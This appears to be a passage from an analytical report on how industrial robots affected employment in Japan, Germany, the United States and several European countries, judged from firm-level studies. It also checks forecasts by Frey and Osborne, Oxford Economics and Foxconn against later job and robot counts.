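The employment effect is surprisingly large, given that robots make up a tiny share of production costs. Adachi and colleagues argue that robot prices fell as the technology advanced, and that robots' ability to do more tasks saved firms far more than the lower prices did. That is plausible, but it makes the estimate harder to interpret, because other improvements in the same industries could have arrived alongside the cheaper robots and caused some of the growth.

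The researchers tried to rule out the possibility that a growing industry's demand changed the price of its robots. They got similar results using the prices other industries paid (0.53 percent more employment) and export prices (0.41 percent). The results also held when they dropped the car and electrical industries, the largest buyers. But the study covers only 13 industries, and it compares them with one another. If the growing industries hired people away from the others, total employment in Japan could have stayed the same.

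### Results for Japanese commuting zones

Adachi and colleagues repeated the analysis for local labour markets so they could compare Japan with the United States. Their shift-share design used each zone's early mix of industries and the fall in those industries' robot prices to predict how many robots the zone would get. The table shows the effect of one more robot per thousand workers, with standard errors.

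| Outcome in the commuting zone | Effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Total employment | +1.9% | 1.0 |
| Manufacturing employment | +5.9% | 2.0 |
| Population | +1.8% | 0.9 |
| Share of the population in work | +0.1 points | 0.2 |
| Average hours per worker | −1.9% | 0.5 |
| Hourly wages | +4.0% | 0.9 |

The comparable American figure for total employment is a fall of 1.7 percent, about as large as the Japanese rise. But the Japanese figure implies 19 additional jobs for every robot, which is more than one machine could plausibly create. Population rose almost as much as employment, so most of the increase probably came from people moving to, or staying in, places with growing industries. Those moves may have reduced employment elsewhere.

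The share of people in work is a better measure because migration affects it less. It did not change significantly in Japan but fell by 0.39 percentage points in the United States, and chance does not easily explain a difference this large. Japan is therefore good evidence that robots need not reduce the share of people in work, but much weaker evidence that they raise it.

The number of workers rose by 1.9 percent, but the hours each of them worked fell by 1.9 percent, so the total amount of work hardly changed. Japanese employers seem to have spread the work among more people. Because hourly wages rose by 4 percent, the average worker still earned about 2 percent more.

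Adachi and colleagues also found signs that employment gains came mainly late in the period they studied. If so, Saito and Nakamura's forecast of a very small loss in the late 1980s could have been correct for those years, even though the long-run effect was different.

### Germany's robots arrived later than predicted

Tani also compared the spread of robots across countries and found that the countries seemed to follow the same path at different times. Robot density grew by about 47 percent a year in each country, and West Germany was 4.9 years behind Japan. Tani suggested that these lags would be useful for prediction.

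On that basis, West Germany should have reached Japan's 1985 robot density in 1990, which would have meant about 57,000 robots for its 7.6 million factory employees. Germany had only about 50,000 in 1994, even after unification had made the country larger. The number of robots had grown by about 21 percent a year since 1985, less than half the predicted rate.

The forecast failed because Tani had measured growth when robots were new and few were in use. Japan's growth also slowed. At 47 percent a year, Japan would have had about 640,000 robots by 1990, far more than it had even in 1998. American forecasters made the same error when they projected the growth of the early 1980s to 1990. Germany's growth was slower than Japan's but lasted longer, and in 1999 the United Nations expected Germany to have 104,000 robots by 2002.

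### What happened to German workers

*German Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2017) covers 1994 to 2014, when Germany went from almost two robots per thousand workers to 7.6, several times the American figure. Dauth and colleagues used Acemoglu and Restrepo's design to compare places, predicting robot adoption in Germany from adoption in other European countries.

German social security records follow individuals from job to job, which the American study's data did not. The researchers could therefore compare people who worked in 1994 in industries that later installed many robots with similar people in industries that installed few. This let them tell whether factories dismissed workers or stopped hiring.

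Dauth and colleagues estimate that robots eliminated about 275,000 German manufacturing jobs over the twenty years. Firms added roughly 130,000 robots in that time, which gives:

**275,000 jobs ÷ 130,000 robots ≈ 2 manufacturing jobs per robot (net, within manufacturing)**

The jobs lost to robots made up about 23 percent of the decline in German manufacturing employment. ITIF, an American technology policy institute, misreports this as a 23 percent fall in employment, which would have meant the loss of well over a million jobs.

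New jobs in services offset the whole loss, so robots had no measurable effect on total employment in the places that received them. If each robot in Germany had eliminated six local jobs, as Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated for the United States, the country would have lost about 780,000. *Adjusting to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2018), a later version of the study, reports that the new jobs were in business services, which firms rather than households buy.

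Some of this growth may not have been new work. If a car maker hires an outside company to run its canteen or its computers, the same jobs move from manufacturing to services in the statistics. German statistics also count temporary agency staff as service workers, even when they work on an assembly line. Such outsourcing would make the loss in manufacturing and the gain in services look larger than they were, but would not change the result for total employment.

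The robots did not make existing factory workers more likely to lose their jobs. Most stayed with the same employer, and many changed occupation within the same plant. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) found that people in exposed industries had more stable employment than others because they took over new tasks in their plants. By several measures, their new jobs were better than their old ones.

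The losses fell on young people who had not yet been hired, because manufacturers created fewer jobs for new entrants to the labour market. Hunt and Hunt had expected the same of American factories. Some young Germans responded by going to university instead of starting vocational training, the traditional route into a factory job. The records cannot fully show what young people lost, because they do not include what someone who never got a factory job would have earned in one.

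Some workers kept their jobs but earned less. In the 2017 version, robots lowered the earnings of medium-skilled workers, mainly machine operators with vocational training, while managers and other highly skilled workers gained. Robots raised output per worker without raising average wages, so labour's share of income fell. Job counts alone would not show these losses.

### Why the American result was different

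Putting the German and American estimates side by side narrows down what needs explaining. Both are local and net.

| Change in jobs per additional robot | United States, 1990–2007 | Germany, 1994–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | about −2 | about −2 |
| Other industries | about −4 | about +2 |
| Total | about −6 | about 0 |

Each robot had much the same effect on factory jobs in Germany as in the United States, but the effect on jobs outside factories differed. Japan differed from both countries because its factories gained jobs.

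The German and American studies used similar designs, so method is unlikely to explain much of the difference between their results. The Japanese study's use of prices could matter more. But Adachi, Kainuma and colleagues (2019) had applied Acemoglu and Restrepo's approach to Japan, using robot counts instead of prices, and found no clear relationship between robots and total employment and a positive one in manufacturing. Using prices may therefore affect how large the Japanese gains appear, but it did not turn a loss like the American one into a gain.

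The data are a more serious concern. Dauth and colleagues point out that a major reclassification of robots makes Japanese figures difficult to compare with those of other countries. Adachi and colleagues found that one such change, the inclusion of clean-room robots, did not affect their results.

Germany and Japan both sell many cars and machines abroad, so their robots might have taken jobs from foreign competitors instead of local workers. The evidence for this is weak. In Japan, cheaper robots were associated with higher domestic sales but no clear change in exports. The export estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase, but domestic customers evidently accounted for most of the growth. In Germany, export growth should have protected factory jobs in particular, yet German factories lost as many jobs per robot as American ones. Exports could still have helped the firms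 that supply manufacturers with services.

**Robot makers.** A country that builds its own robots gains manufacturing jobs that an importer does not. RIETI, a Japanese government research institute, lists domestic production among the peculiarities of Japan's experience. But when Adachi and colleagues excluded workers who make robots from their employment figures, their main findings did not change. Robot making also employs few people, as the American companies of the 1980s showed.

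Tani found that Japan used an unusually large number of robots for assembly in electronics, while other countries used theirs mainly for welding in car plants. Some of the Japanese machines placed tiny components on circuit boards, faster and more precisely than a person could. Such machines may let firms make products they could not otherwise make cheaply, whereas a welding robot usually takes over an existing job. This could help explain why Japanese factories gained jobs and German ones did not. However, it can be only part of the explanation, because the Japanese result did not depend on any one application and held even without the electrical industry.

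Ageing probably encouraged German and Japanese firms to buy robots, as Acemoglu and Restrepo argue, and firms that cannot find enough workers can install robots without dismissing anyone. But ageing fits the timing of Japan's boom poorly. Japan installed robots fastest in the 1980s, when its factory workforce was growing and its working-age population had not yet begun to shrink. Ageing is a more plausible explanation for Germany, because a plant with many workers near retirement can shrink by hiring fewer young people. That would explain how German firms cut jobs, but not the new jobs in services.

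**Unions and job security.** German employees can elect works councils, which have a legal right to be consulted about workplace changes and can block some of them. Large Japanese firms offered long-term employment, paid people according to seniority, and negotiated with unions that represented a whole company instead of one occupation. A welder at one of these firms could therefore accept a robot and expect to be moved to another job. Adachi and colleagues suggest that these Japanese practices reduced opposition to robots and helped the country adopt them early.

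This explanation fits the German evidence well. Strong job protection would lead firms to retrain existing workers and hire fewer new ones, and German firms did both, though the total number of factory jobs still fell. It could also explain why German shops and builders did not lose customers as American ones did, since factory workers who were already employed kept their jobs.

However, job security does not explain why German business services grew, and the comparison covers only a few countries, which differ in many other ways. A stronger test would compare plants in the same country and industry that installed similar robots, some with works councils and some without.

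## Employment in the firms that bought robots and in their competitors

Most forecasters of the early 1980s assumed that the plants that installed robots would be the ones to cut jobs. Comparisons between regions and countries cannot show whether they were right, but economists have since tested the assumption in six countries using records of which firms bought robots. Adopters usually gained employees relative to similar firms, while their competitors lost jobs. In France, competitors appear to have lost more jobs than adopters gained. Production workers often lost pay or work even when their employer was growing.

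### Growth at the adopting firms

*Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2020) uses an annual survey of about 1,900 Spanish manufacturers to track firms' robot use and employment from 1990 to 2016. Between 1998 and 2016, employment grew by more than 50 percent at firms that had adopted robots by 1998 and fell by more than 20 percent at firms that never adopted them. But the adopters were larger and more productive to begin with. To make the comparison fairer, Koch and colleagues estimated how likely each firm was to buy robots, given its earlier characteristics, and gave more weight to the non-adopters that most resembled adopters.

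*Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) combined a government survey, robot suppliers' client lists, customs records and tax files, and found 598 French manufacturers that bought robots between 2010 and 2015. These manufacturers were 1 percent of the firms in the sample but had 20 percent of manufacturing jobs. The paper compared them with firms in the same industry and area, adjusting for initial size and productivity.

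Most robot buyers in the Netherlands and Denmark import their machines, so researchers can use customs records to identify these buyers. Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025), in *Robots and Workers*, found 218 adopters among 46,914 Dutch industrial firms. Humlum (2021), in *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics*, paired each of 454 Danish adopters with a firm in the same industry. In the three years before the adopter bought robots, the two firms had similar sales and spent a similar share of their payroll on production-line workers.

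The table shows how adopters changed relative to the comparison firms.

| Country and period | Output | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Spain, 1990–2016 | +20 to 25% | about +10% |
| France, 2010–2015 | +20% | +10.9% (hours worked) |
| Netherlands, 2009–2020 | +14.9% | +4.3% (hours worked) |
| Denmark, 1995–2015 | +20% | +8% (total pay, not jobs) |

Output grew faster than employment in all four countries, so adopters needed less labour for each unit they made. Their workforces still did not shrink, because they sold much more. The French gain in hours worked was about half as large, at 5.4 percent, when the researchers gave more weight to firms with more employees.

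Studies in North America found similar results. Dixon, Hong and Wu (2021), in *The Robot Revolution*, found that Canadian firms that invested in robots increased their total employment. *Robots and Work*, a study of American manufacturing plants from 2010 to 2022, reports that employment at plants that adopted robots rose 15 percent relative to plants in the same industry and labour market. Their job advertisements rose by about 150 percent. Such a large increase suggests that many of these plants were expanding anyway.

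### How an industry can lose jobs while adopters hire

Job growth at firms that adopt robots is weak evidence about employment across the industry, as an invented example shows. Firms A and B both make metal brackets. Each sells 1,000 boxes a month and needs 10 workers per 100 boxes, so each employs 100 people. Firm A then buys robots and needs only 7 workers per 100 boxes. It cuts its price and sells 600 more boxes a month, 200 to new customers and 400 to customers who used to buy from B.

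| | Firm A (robots) | Firm B (no robots) | Both firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes sold before | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Boxes sold after | 1,600 | 600 | 2,200 |
| Workers before | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Workers after | 112 | 60 | 172 |

In a hypothetical industry of two firms with 100 workers each, Firm A buys robots and hires 12 people, while Firm B buys none and cuts 40 jobs. The industry loses 28 jobs, but an economist who compared the two firms' growth might conclude that robots had raised A's employment by 52 percent, because the comparison counts B's losses as A's gains.

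A forecaster who assumed fixed output would have made a different mistake. At 1,000 boxes, A's robots would eliminate 30 jobs, so the forecaster would predict a loss of 30 jobs at A. That prediction is wrong for A but close to the industry's actual loss. It would not always be close, because the industry total depends on where A's extra sales come from. If B lost only 120 boxes, it would cut 12 jobs and total employment in the industry would not change. The industry loses jobs when more than a fifth of A's new sales are taken from B.

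Economists have found in several countries that firms with robots take business from their competitors, which then employ fewer people. In France, Acemoglu and colleagues measured how much each firm's sales overlapped with those of robot adopters. When adoption by a firm's competitors was 10 percentage points higher, the firm's employment fell by 2.5 percent. Koch and colleagues estimate that Spanish non-adopters lose 10 percent of their jobs when firms with robots make half of their industry's sales. That is 2 percent for every 10 percentage points of sales, close to the French figure. Spanish non-adopters were also more likely to close as robots spread through their industry. In the Netherlands, a one-standard-deviation increase in competitors' adoption reduced a non-adopter's hours of work by 6 percent.

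Acemoglu and colleagues then added up the gains and losses in France. Adopters' growth raised industry employment by 0.7 percent, but competitors' losses lowered it by 3.9 percent, for a net fall of 3.2 percent. This is the best direct evidence that adopters can hire while their industry sheds jobs, but it depends on estimates that give more weight to larger employers. If every firm counts equally, the same formula gives a gain of about 0.5 percent. Weighting by employment makes more sense for a national total, because large firms have most of the jobs. However, the weighted estimate of competitors' losses is imprecise, so the French data are better evidence that competitors lost jobs than of how many the industry lost.

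The results elsewhere are less negative. *Robots and Work* reports that gains and losses roughly cancelled out within American industries. The Spanish figures don't show whether total employment rose or fell. If adopters and non-adopters each had half of an industry's jobs, a 10 percent gain at adopters would offset a 10 percent loss at non-adopters. But Koch and colleagues measured the adopters' gain relative to non-adopters, so if non-adopters were losing jobs to adopters, part of the measured gain is actually that loss. The adopters' own gain would then be smaller than 10 percent, and the industry in this example would have lost jobs overall.

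These industry totals exclude jobs that cheaper goods create in other industries and jobs lost abroad. The jobs lost abroad could matter in Spain, where exporters were more likely than other firms to buy robots and could take sales from foreign competitors. A local comparison, such as Acemoglu and Restrepo's study of American commuting zones, counts adopters together with competitors in the same area, so it can show job losses even where every adopter is hiring.

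### Growing firms buy robots

Robots go mainly to firms that are already successful. A typical Danish adopter had about 58 employees in the year before it bought robots, while a typical firm in the same industry had 11. In France, 13 percent of the largest 1 percent of firms in each industry bought robots, but almost none of the smallest fifth did. Larger firms can spread the fixed costs of installation over more output.

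Researchers can adjust for a firm's size fairly easily, but adjusting for its expectations is much harder. Suppose a company with 100 employees wins a contract that would require 30 more workers, or 15 if it buys robots. It buys the robots and hires 15 people. The records show that the firm installed robots and its employment grew by 15 percent, even though the robots halved its hiring.

The weighting in Spain and the matching in Denmark adjust only for differences between firms that researchers can observe. Humlum assumes that if only one of two matched firms buys robots, it is because that firm could install them more cheaply or easily. If the firm bought them because it had just won a large contract, the estimate makes the effect of robots on employment look more favourable than it was. About 10 percent of the Danish comparison firms also bought robots within four years, which biases the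 estimates in the opposite direction, towards zero.

Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes*, found clear signs in French data for 1994 to 2013 that faster-growing firms were more likely to buy robots. In the four years before their first purchase, robot importers' sales and employment both grew about 9 percent more than other firms'. Their lead in employment gradually disappeared after the purchase. A simple before-and-after comparison still showed about 11 percent more employees at adopters, but much of that growth came before they bought robots.

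Bonfiglioli and colleagues therefore looked for firms with a reason to automate that had nothing to do with their current orders. They multiplied two measures:

**Exposure = how much other firms in the industry used robots at the start × share of the firm's 1994 jobs that robots could do**

A car parts maker with many assemblers scores high on exposure to robots. A winery scores low even if it employs many people in manual jobs, because few wineries used robots. The researchers then compared long-run employment growth at high- and low-exposure firms in the same industry.

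Firms more exposed to robots lost jobs relative to others. Firms with many replaceable jobs lost employment relative to firms with few at a rate 0.36 percent a year higher in an industry well suited to robots than in one poorly suited to them. Over 17 years this adds up to about 6 percent. Bonfiglioli and colleagues conclude that rising demand leads firms to hire and automate at the same time, while automation by itself reduces employment.

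Their design addresses selection better than matching does, but it has a serious weakness. Only 576 of the 36,584 firms in the main comparison began importing robots, and leaving those firms out did not change the estimated job losses. Some of the remaining firms may have bought robots from French suppliers, but the exposure measure may also reflect something else that hurt firms with many manual workers, such as other kinds of machinery or competition from robot adopters. The result also disappeared when the researchers measured exposure with American robot data, which divide manufacturing into only 13 industries.

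Using similar French data, the economist Philippe Aghion and co-authors found the opposite, that automation raised employment at the firms that invested in it. But they counted investment in industrial equipment of all kinds as automation. When Bonfiglioli and colleagues broadened their own definition to include other machines for lifting, handling and welding, the job losses became too small to distinguish from zero, so part of the disagreement is about what counts as automation. The narrower measure is more relevant to forecasts about robots. Mileni Munari reports that Aghion's team has since found that workers at firms that did not automate were worse off. In Munari's economic model, such losses occur because automating firms take business from their competitors.

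Dutch data on automation of all kinds fit the pattern that Bonfiglioli and colleagues describe. In *Firm-Level Automation*, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2020) found that firms that automate generally grow faster than others, but that their employment growth slows markedly around the time they automate.

This evidence strongly supports the conclusion that firms with robots usually do not shrink relative to others. It does not show that the robots caused their growth, and Bonfiglioli and colleagues' results suggest that many of these firms would have hired more people without robots. The early forecasters' assumption poorly described what happens to a plant's total employment, but it may have been right about the effect of the robots themselves.

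### Small investments and scarce workers

If firms buy robots because they cannot find workers, some of the jobs that robots take over would otherwise have stayed vacant. Economists Efraim Benmelech and Michal Zator found that investment in robots had remained small and came largely from firms short of labour. Kellogg Insight's *The Robots Are Not Coming* (2022) reports that robots make up about 2.1 percent of capital spending in manufacturing and 0.3 percent of equipment investment in the whole economy. Investment in information technology took off about ten years after businesses began to adopt it, but investment in robots has not accelerated in a similar way.

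Robots' small share of spending limits the damage they could have done nationally, but they could still have had large effects in a few industries. Kellogg Insight also cites the growth of firms that adopted robots as a sign that robots can lead to more hiring. That growth is weak support for optimism about total employment because it doesn't account for jobs lost at competitors.

Other research supports the labour shortage explanation. *Robot Adoption at German Plants* cites earlier work by Zator that linked labour scarcity to automation at German firms. In Denmark, Pozzoli and co-authors found that firms imported fewer robots when migrants made up a larger share of the local population.

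Labour costs also affect whether firms adopt robots. Erik Brynjolfsson and co-authors studied about 240,000 American manufacturing firms from 1992 to 2021 and found that a 10 percent higher minimum wage made a firm about 8 percent more likely to adopt robots (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Top AI economist who found 'significant and disproportionate impact' on entry-level jobs*). The result was almost the same when they compared firms in neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border, which share a local economy but have different minimum wages. The effect is small in absolute terms because few firms buy robots. If 100 out of 10,000 firms would otherwise have adopted them, the higher minimum wage would add about eight.

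In these cases employers are using robots in place of workers they could have hired, so a labour shortage cannot explain all robot purchases. The study did not measure employment after the firms bought the robots. A minimum wage gives firms a reason to automate that does not depend on demand for their products, but it can also affect hiring directly, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the robots.

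### What happened to individual workers

A growing firm can still cut particular jobs. In Denmark, Humlum found that firms that adopted robots reduced their spending on production workers' pay by about 20 percent and increased their spending on pay for engineers, researchers and skilled technicians by about 30 percent. The production workers included welders and assemblers, two of the groups Ayres and Miller had considered most at risk. Humlum also used a model of the whole economy to estimate that robots caused about a quarter of the fall in production workers' share of Danish employment since 1990.

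The Spanish results conflict with this. Koch and colleagues found no job losses at adopting firms for any group of workers, including low-skilled workers. The French results lie in between. Acemoglu and colleagues found that production workers' share of employment at adopters fell by 1.6 percentage points, but total hours at those firms rose by 10.9 percent, so the amount of production work may still have increased. The Danish figures measure pay instead of jobs, which may account for part of the difference.

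Dixon and colleagues found that Canadian firms that invested in robots employed fewer managers, and that each remaining supervisor oversaw more people. One possible reason is that supervisors don't have to check how fast or how consistently a robot works. The early forecasts concentrated on welders, painters and assemblers, and mostly overlooked their managers.

*What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2020) followed Dutch workers between 2000 and 2016 at firms whose spending on automation suddenly jumped, covering all private industries outside finance. Workers already at these firms became more likely to leave. Over five years, they lost wages equal to 10 percent of one year's earnings. Wage rates changed little, so most of the loss came from working less. Unemployment and other benefits replaced only part of it.

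These losses were more gradual than those after a mass layoff, and automation displaced far fewer workers. In the published version of the study, Bessen and colleagues report larger losses at smaller firms. They found no such losses when firms invested in computers, so the harm did not come from new technology in general. But their measure covers many kinds of automation, and robots alone could have had a different effect.

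Acemoglu and colleagues studied Dutch firms that adopted robots and divided their workers by type of job. In their first comparison, hourly wages fell by about 5 percent for manual workers in routine jobs and rose by about 3.5 percent for everyone else. Much of this difference arose because, even before buying robots, these firms employed people with higher earning potential in the jobs that robots could not do.

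When the researchers followed the same individuals over time, the wage gain for other workers fell to 1.5 percent. They describe the effects as roughly half as large as before, but the wage loss for routine manual workers shrank by much more, to 0.8 percent, which is too small to distinguish from zero. These workers' wages still fell by 2.3 percent relative to those of colleagues at the same firm. They were also about 1 percentage point less likely to remain employed, and strict Dutch dismissal rules may have kept this effect small.

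After firms adopted robots, their existing employees worked about 2 percent fewer hours, but total hours rose because the firms hired new people. Robots at competing firms also raised some workers' wages but lowered those of routine manual workers, even if their own employer had not bought any robots.

In the Netherlands, older workers and those with long service bore a disproportionate share of the losses, whereas in Germany the harm fell on young people looking for factory jobs. Humlum estimates that older production workers also lost the most in Denmark, because younger ones had time to move into technical and other growing occupations. Without such moves, production workers' wage losses would have been eight times as large.

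## Forecasts of the 2010s for factory jobs

Before economists had published most of these studies of firms, forecasters were predicting a new wave of automation driven by cheaper robots and machine learning (software that finds patterns in data). In 2011 the chairman of Foxconn, a Taiwanese company that assembles electronics in China, said it would have a million robots within three years. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. In 2019 the consultancy Oxford Economics forecast that robots would eliminate up to 20 million factory jobs by 2030.

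Foxconn missed its robot target by a wide margin, and the world has far too few robots to be on course for 20 million lost jobs. The 47 percent figure was an estimate of the share of jobs that could technically be automated, so later employment figures cannot disprove it, but the ratings behind it poorly predicted which factory jobs would shrink.

### How Frey and Osborne rated 702 occupations

Frey and Osborne started with a US Labor Department database that describes the skills and tasks of each occupation. With a group of machine learning researchers, they labelled the 70 occupations they felt surest about as either automatable or not. An occupation counted as automatable if state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do every task in it, given enough data.

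They then took nine measures of possible obstacles to automation from the database. Three concerned physical work: finger dexterity, manual dexterity and working in cramped spaces. The other six covered creative and social skills, such as originality and negotiation. They trained a statistical model to distinguish the two groups of labelled occupations by these measures, then used it to estimate the probability that each of the 702 occupations was automatable. Roughly speaking, an occupation received a high rating if it resembled those the experts had labelled automatable.

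Frey and Osborne classed occupations with ratings above 0.7 as high risk, and these occupations accounted for 47 percent of American jobs. The total depends on this cutoff, because an occupation with a million workers adds a million jobs at a rating of 0.71 and none at 0.69.

To test the model, they trained it on half of the labelled occupations and had it predict the labels of the other half, repeating this a hundred times with different halves. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, the model rated the first higher about 89 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the experts applied their labels consistently, but no evidence that the labels were right, because the test compared the model with the experts' opinions, not with jobs that machines had taken over.

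Frey and Osborne's forecasts for factory work are particularly weak in their treatment of dexterity. They thought engineers were unlikely to fully solve the problems of robot perception and handling within a decade or two, yet the occupations they classed as high risk required, on average, slightly more finger dexterity and much more manual dexterity than the low-risk ones. They also wrote that industrial robots had already taken over the routine tasks of most factory operatives, which is implausible for a country with only about 1.4 robots per thousand workers in the late 2000s.

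Frey and Osborne gave the timing as "perhaps over the next decade or two" and did not estimate how many jobs firms would actually automate. They warned that wages, equipment prices, regulation and public resistance would affect the pace. Both have since objected to reading the 47 percent as a prediction of mass unemployment. But they had encouraged that reading by describing the ratings as a rough timeline, in which the highest-rated occupations would probably go first. They also expected most of the remaining production jobs to diminish over the following decades. Both claims can be checked against employment data.

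### The ratings and later employment

The table compares their ratings with job counts for May 2013 and May 2025 from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2014 and 2026). The selection includes large occupations and some of the biggest gains and losses.

| Occupation | Rating | Jobs in 2013 | Jobs in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milling and planing machine operators | 0.98 | 24,000 | 12,000 | −48% |
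| Team and other general assemblers | 0.97 (team assemblers) | 1,309,000 | 1,405,000 | +7% |
| Electrical and electronic assemblers | 0.95–0.97 | 253,000 | 247,000 | −3% |
| Welders and cutters | 0.94 | 352,000 | 416,000 | +18% |
| Drilling and boring machine operators | 0.94 | 20,000 | 5,000 | −76% |
| Sewing machine operators | 0.89 | 143,000 | 105,000 | −27% |
| Bakers | 0.89 | 165,000 | 236,000 | +43% |
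| Computer-controlled machine tool operators | 0.86 | 140,000 | 169,000 | +21% |
| Machinists | 0.65 | 391,000 | 287,000 | −27% |
| Structural metal fabricators | 0.41 | 78,000 | 52,000 | −33% |
| **All production occupations** | | **8,765,000** | **8,566,000** | **−2%** |

Welders and drilling machine operators had the same rating, but the number of welders grew by almost a fifth, while drilling machine operators lost three-quarters of their jobs. Structural metal fabricators had a much lower rating than either, and a third of their jobs disappeared. Outcomes also differed among the occupations that the experts had labelled by hand as automatable. Since then, the number of sewing machine operators has fallen by a quarter, the number of electronic equipment assemblers has changed little, and the number of computer-controlled machine tool operators has grown by a fifth.

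The bureau revised its job categories and survey methods between the two dates, so small changes mean little. Some large changes probably occurred because the same workshops changed equipment. Operators of drilling, milling and lathe machines lost about 52,000 jobs in total, while operators of computer-controlled machine tools gained 30,000.

Production jobs as a whole fell by only 200,000, but total American jobs grew by 17 percent over the same period, so production's share fell from 6.6 to 5.5 percent. If it had kept its 2013 share, there would have been about 1.7 million more production jobs in 2025. Frey and Osborne were right that production work would decline relative to other work, though this decline has many causes besides automation and continues a much older trend. Their longest horizon runs to about 2033, so a steeper fall is still possible, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics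 projects a loss of only about 100,000 production jobs, or 1.1 percent, between 2024 and 2034.

Checks that cover the whole economy found that higher ratings were weakly associated with job loss. ITIF's *Oops* compared the ratings with changes in American employment from 2013 to 2021 and found a correlation of 0.26, so differences in the ratings accounted for only about 7 percent of the variation in job growth. Even that may overstate their predictive value, because many of the high ratings went to routine jobs, which had been disappearing for decades. But ITIF also treats the 47 percent as a prediction of job losses and wrongly cites the 16 million jobs the country added as evidence against it.

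European data show a similar pattern. *Assessing the employment impact of technological change and automation*, a paper from the European Union's vocational training agency, found that occupations with high automation ratings were more likely than others to grow slowly or shrink. On average, though, these occupations shrank by only 2 percent over the five years after the predictions.

In 2022 the Bureau of Labor Statistics published a study of 27 occupations that prominent writers on automation had cited as at risk. Employment in these occupations rose by 7.5 percent between 2008 and 2018, slightly faster than employment overall. The number of welders fell by 17 percent between 1999 and 2009 but by only 1 percent between 2008 and 2018, when the new technology should have sped up the losses. The study also found that very steep declines were unusual. Occupations that shrank by at least 25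 percent a decade between 1999 and 2018, a rate that eliminates 44 percent of jobs in twenty years, had employed only 9 percent of workers in 1999.

The ratings could also be too low for some jobs. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) describes renewed concern that forecasts like this one understate the range of occupations that newer AI could affect. This concern matters more for office jobs than for factory jobs.

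### Oxford Economics' forecast of 20 million lost jobs

Unlike Frey and Osborne, Oxford Economics forecast both the number of robots and the number of jobs they would eliminate. Its report *How Robots Change the World* (2019) put the world's stock at 2.25 million robots and expected as many as 20 million by 2030, including 14 million in China. It forecast that robots would eliminate up to 20 million manufacturing jobs by then. *Industrial robots may displace 20M manufacturing jobs by 2030* (Urquhart, 2019) reported that this was 8.5 percent of the world's manufacturing workforce, and that Oxford Economics expected new jobs to appear at nearly the same rate. The 20 million is therefore the number of factory jobs lost before counting new jobs elsewhere, not a forecast of higher unemployment.

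The two headline numbers imply a ratio of jobs to robots:

**20 million jobs ÷ (20 million − 2.25 million) robots ≈ 1.1 factory jobs per additional robot**

This ratio is lower than the one in press coverage of the report. Good Morning America's *Robots could replace 20 million manufacturing jobs worldwide by 2030* gives an average of 1.6 manufacturing workers displaced by each new robot, which would mean 28 million lost jobs. But the lower ratio matches Oxford Economics' estimate, reported by TechRepublic, that robots had eliminated 1.7 million factory jobs since 2000. The stock of robots had tripled over about two decades, an increase of 1.5 million, so that estimate also works out to about 1.1 jobs per robot. Oxford Economics evidently predicted greater job losses almost entirely because it expected more robots, rather than because it expected each robot to displace more workers.

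The robot count is therefore the main thing to check. The stock had to grow by about 22 percent a year to rise from 2.25 million robots in 2019 to 20 million in 2030. The table compares steady growth at that rate with the actual stock in 2025 and a projected stock for 2030. The projection assumes that the stock keeps growing by 9 percent a year, the rate that the International Federation of Robotics reported for 2025. The job figures use the ratio of 1.1.

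| | Steady path to the forecast | Record, then 9% growth |
|---|---|---|
| World stock in 2025 | 7.4 million | 5 million |
| Factory jobs lost, 2019–2025 | 5.8 million | 3.1 million |
| World stock in 2030 | 20 million | 7.7 million |
| Factory jobs lost, 2019–2030 | 20 million | 6.1 million |

The starting count of 2.25 million may refer to a year before 2019, in which case actual growth is further behind the forecast. To reach the forecast by 2030, the world stock would have to grow by an average of 3 million robots a year, about five times the number firms installed in 2025. China is no closer to its forecast. It had about 2 million robots in 2024 and would need seven times as many by 2030. The Boston Consulting Group's forecast that the world stock would grow by about 10 percent a year to 2025 was much more accurate.

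Oxford Economics wrote "as many as" and "up to", so any smaller number is technically consistent with its forecast, but a ceiling more than twice the likely outcome is of little use to a government deciding how many workers it may have to retrain. The job figures in the right-hand column are only estimates. If each robot displaced 1.6 jobs, the loss by 2025 would be 4.4 million instead of 3.1 million.

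In December 2024 the consultancy reviewed its own forecast in *AI and robots in 2025*. Lambert (2024) wrote that the prediction of rapid robot adoption in manufacturing "was on target" and that robots had arrived "ahead of schedule". As evidence, Lambert cited a surge in robot density, particularly in China and South Korea, and much greater use of collaborative robots, which work alongside people. The review repeated the forecast of 20 million displaced jobs but did not estimate how many had been displaced so far, or compare the world stock of robots with the 20 million expected by 2030. The stock was about 4.6 million at the end of 2024, when a steady path to 20 million would have reached 6 million. The review therefore supports the claim that robot use was growing, but not that it was on schedule.

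Robot density is a poor substitute for either count, because it rises when factories cut workers as well as when they add robots. It also depends on uncertain employment figures. The International Federation of Robotics put the world average at 177 robots per 10,000 employees in 2024, but in November 2026 it announced that the average had risen to a new peak of 152. Both figures can be right only if the federation changed how it calculated density or revised its data.

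### Foxconn's million robots

Oxford Economics expected 70 percent of the world's robots to be in China by 2030. Foxconn, one of the country's largest private employers, had made a more ambitious forecast for its own factories. According to Xinhua's *Foxconn to replace workers with 1 million robots in 3 years* (2011), its chairman, Terry Gou, told workers at a company dance party in July 2011 that Foxconn would replace some of them with a million robots within three years. It had 10,000 at the time, and Gou expected 300,000 the next year. The robots would do simple, routine work such as spraying, welding and assembly. International Business Times' *Foxconn plans to use 1 million robots in 3 years* gives the same numbers and adds that a source close to the company confirmed the remarks.

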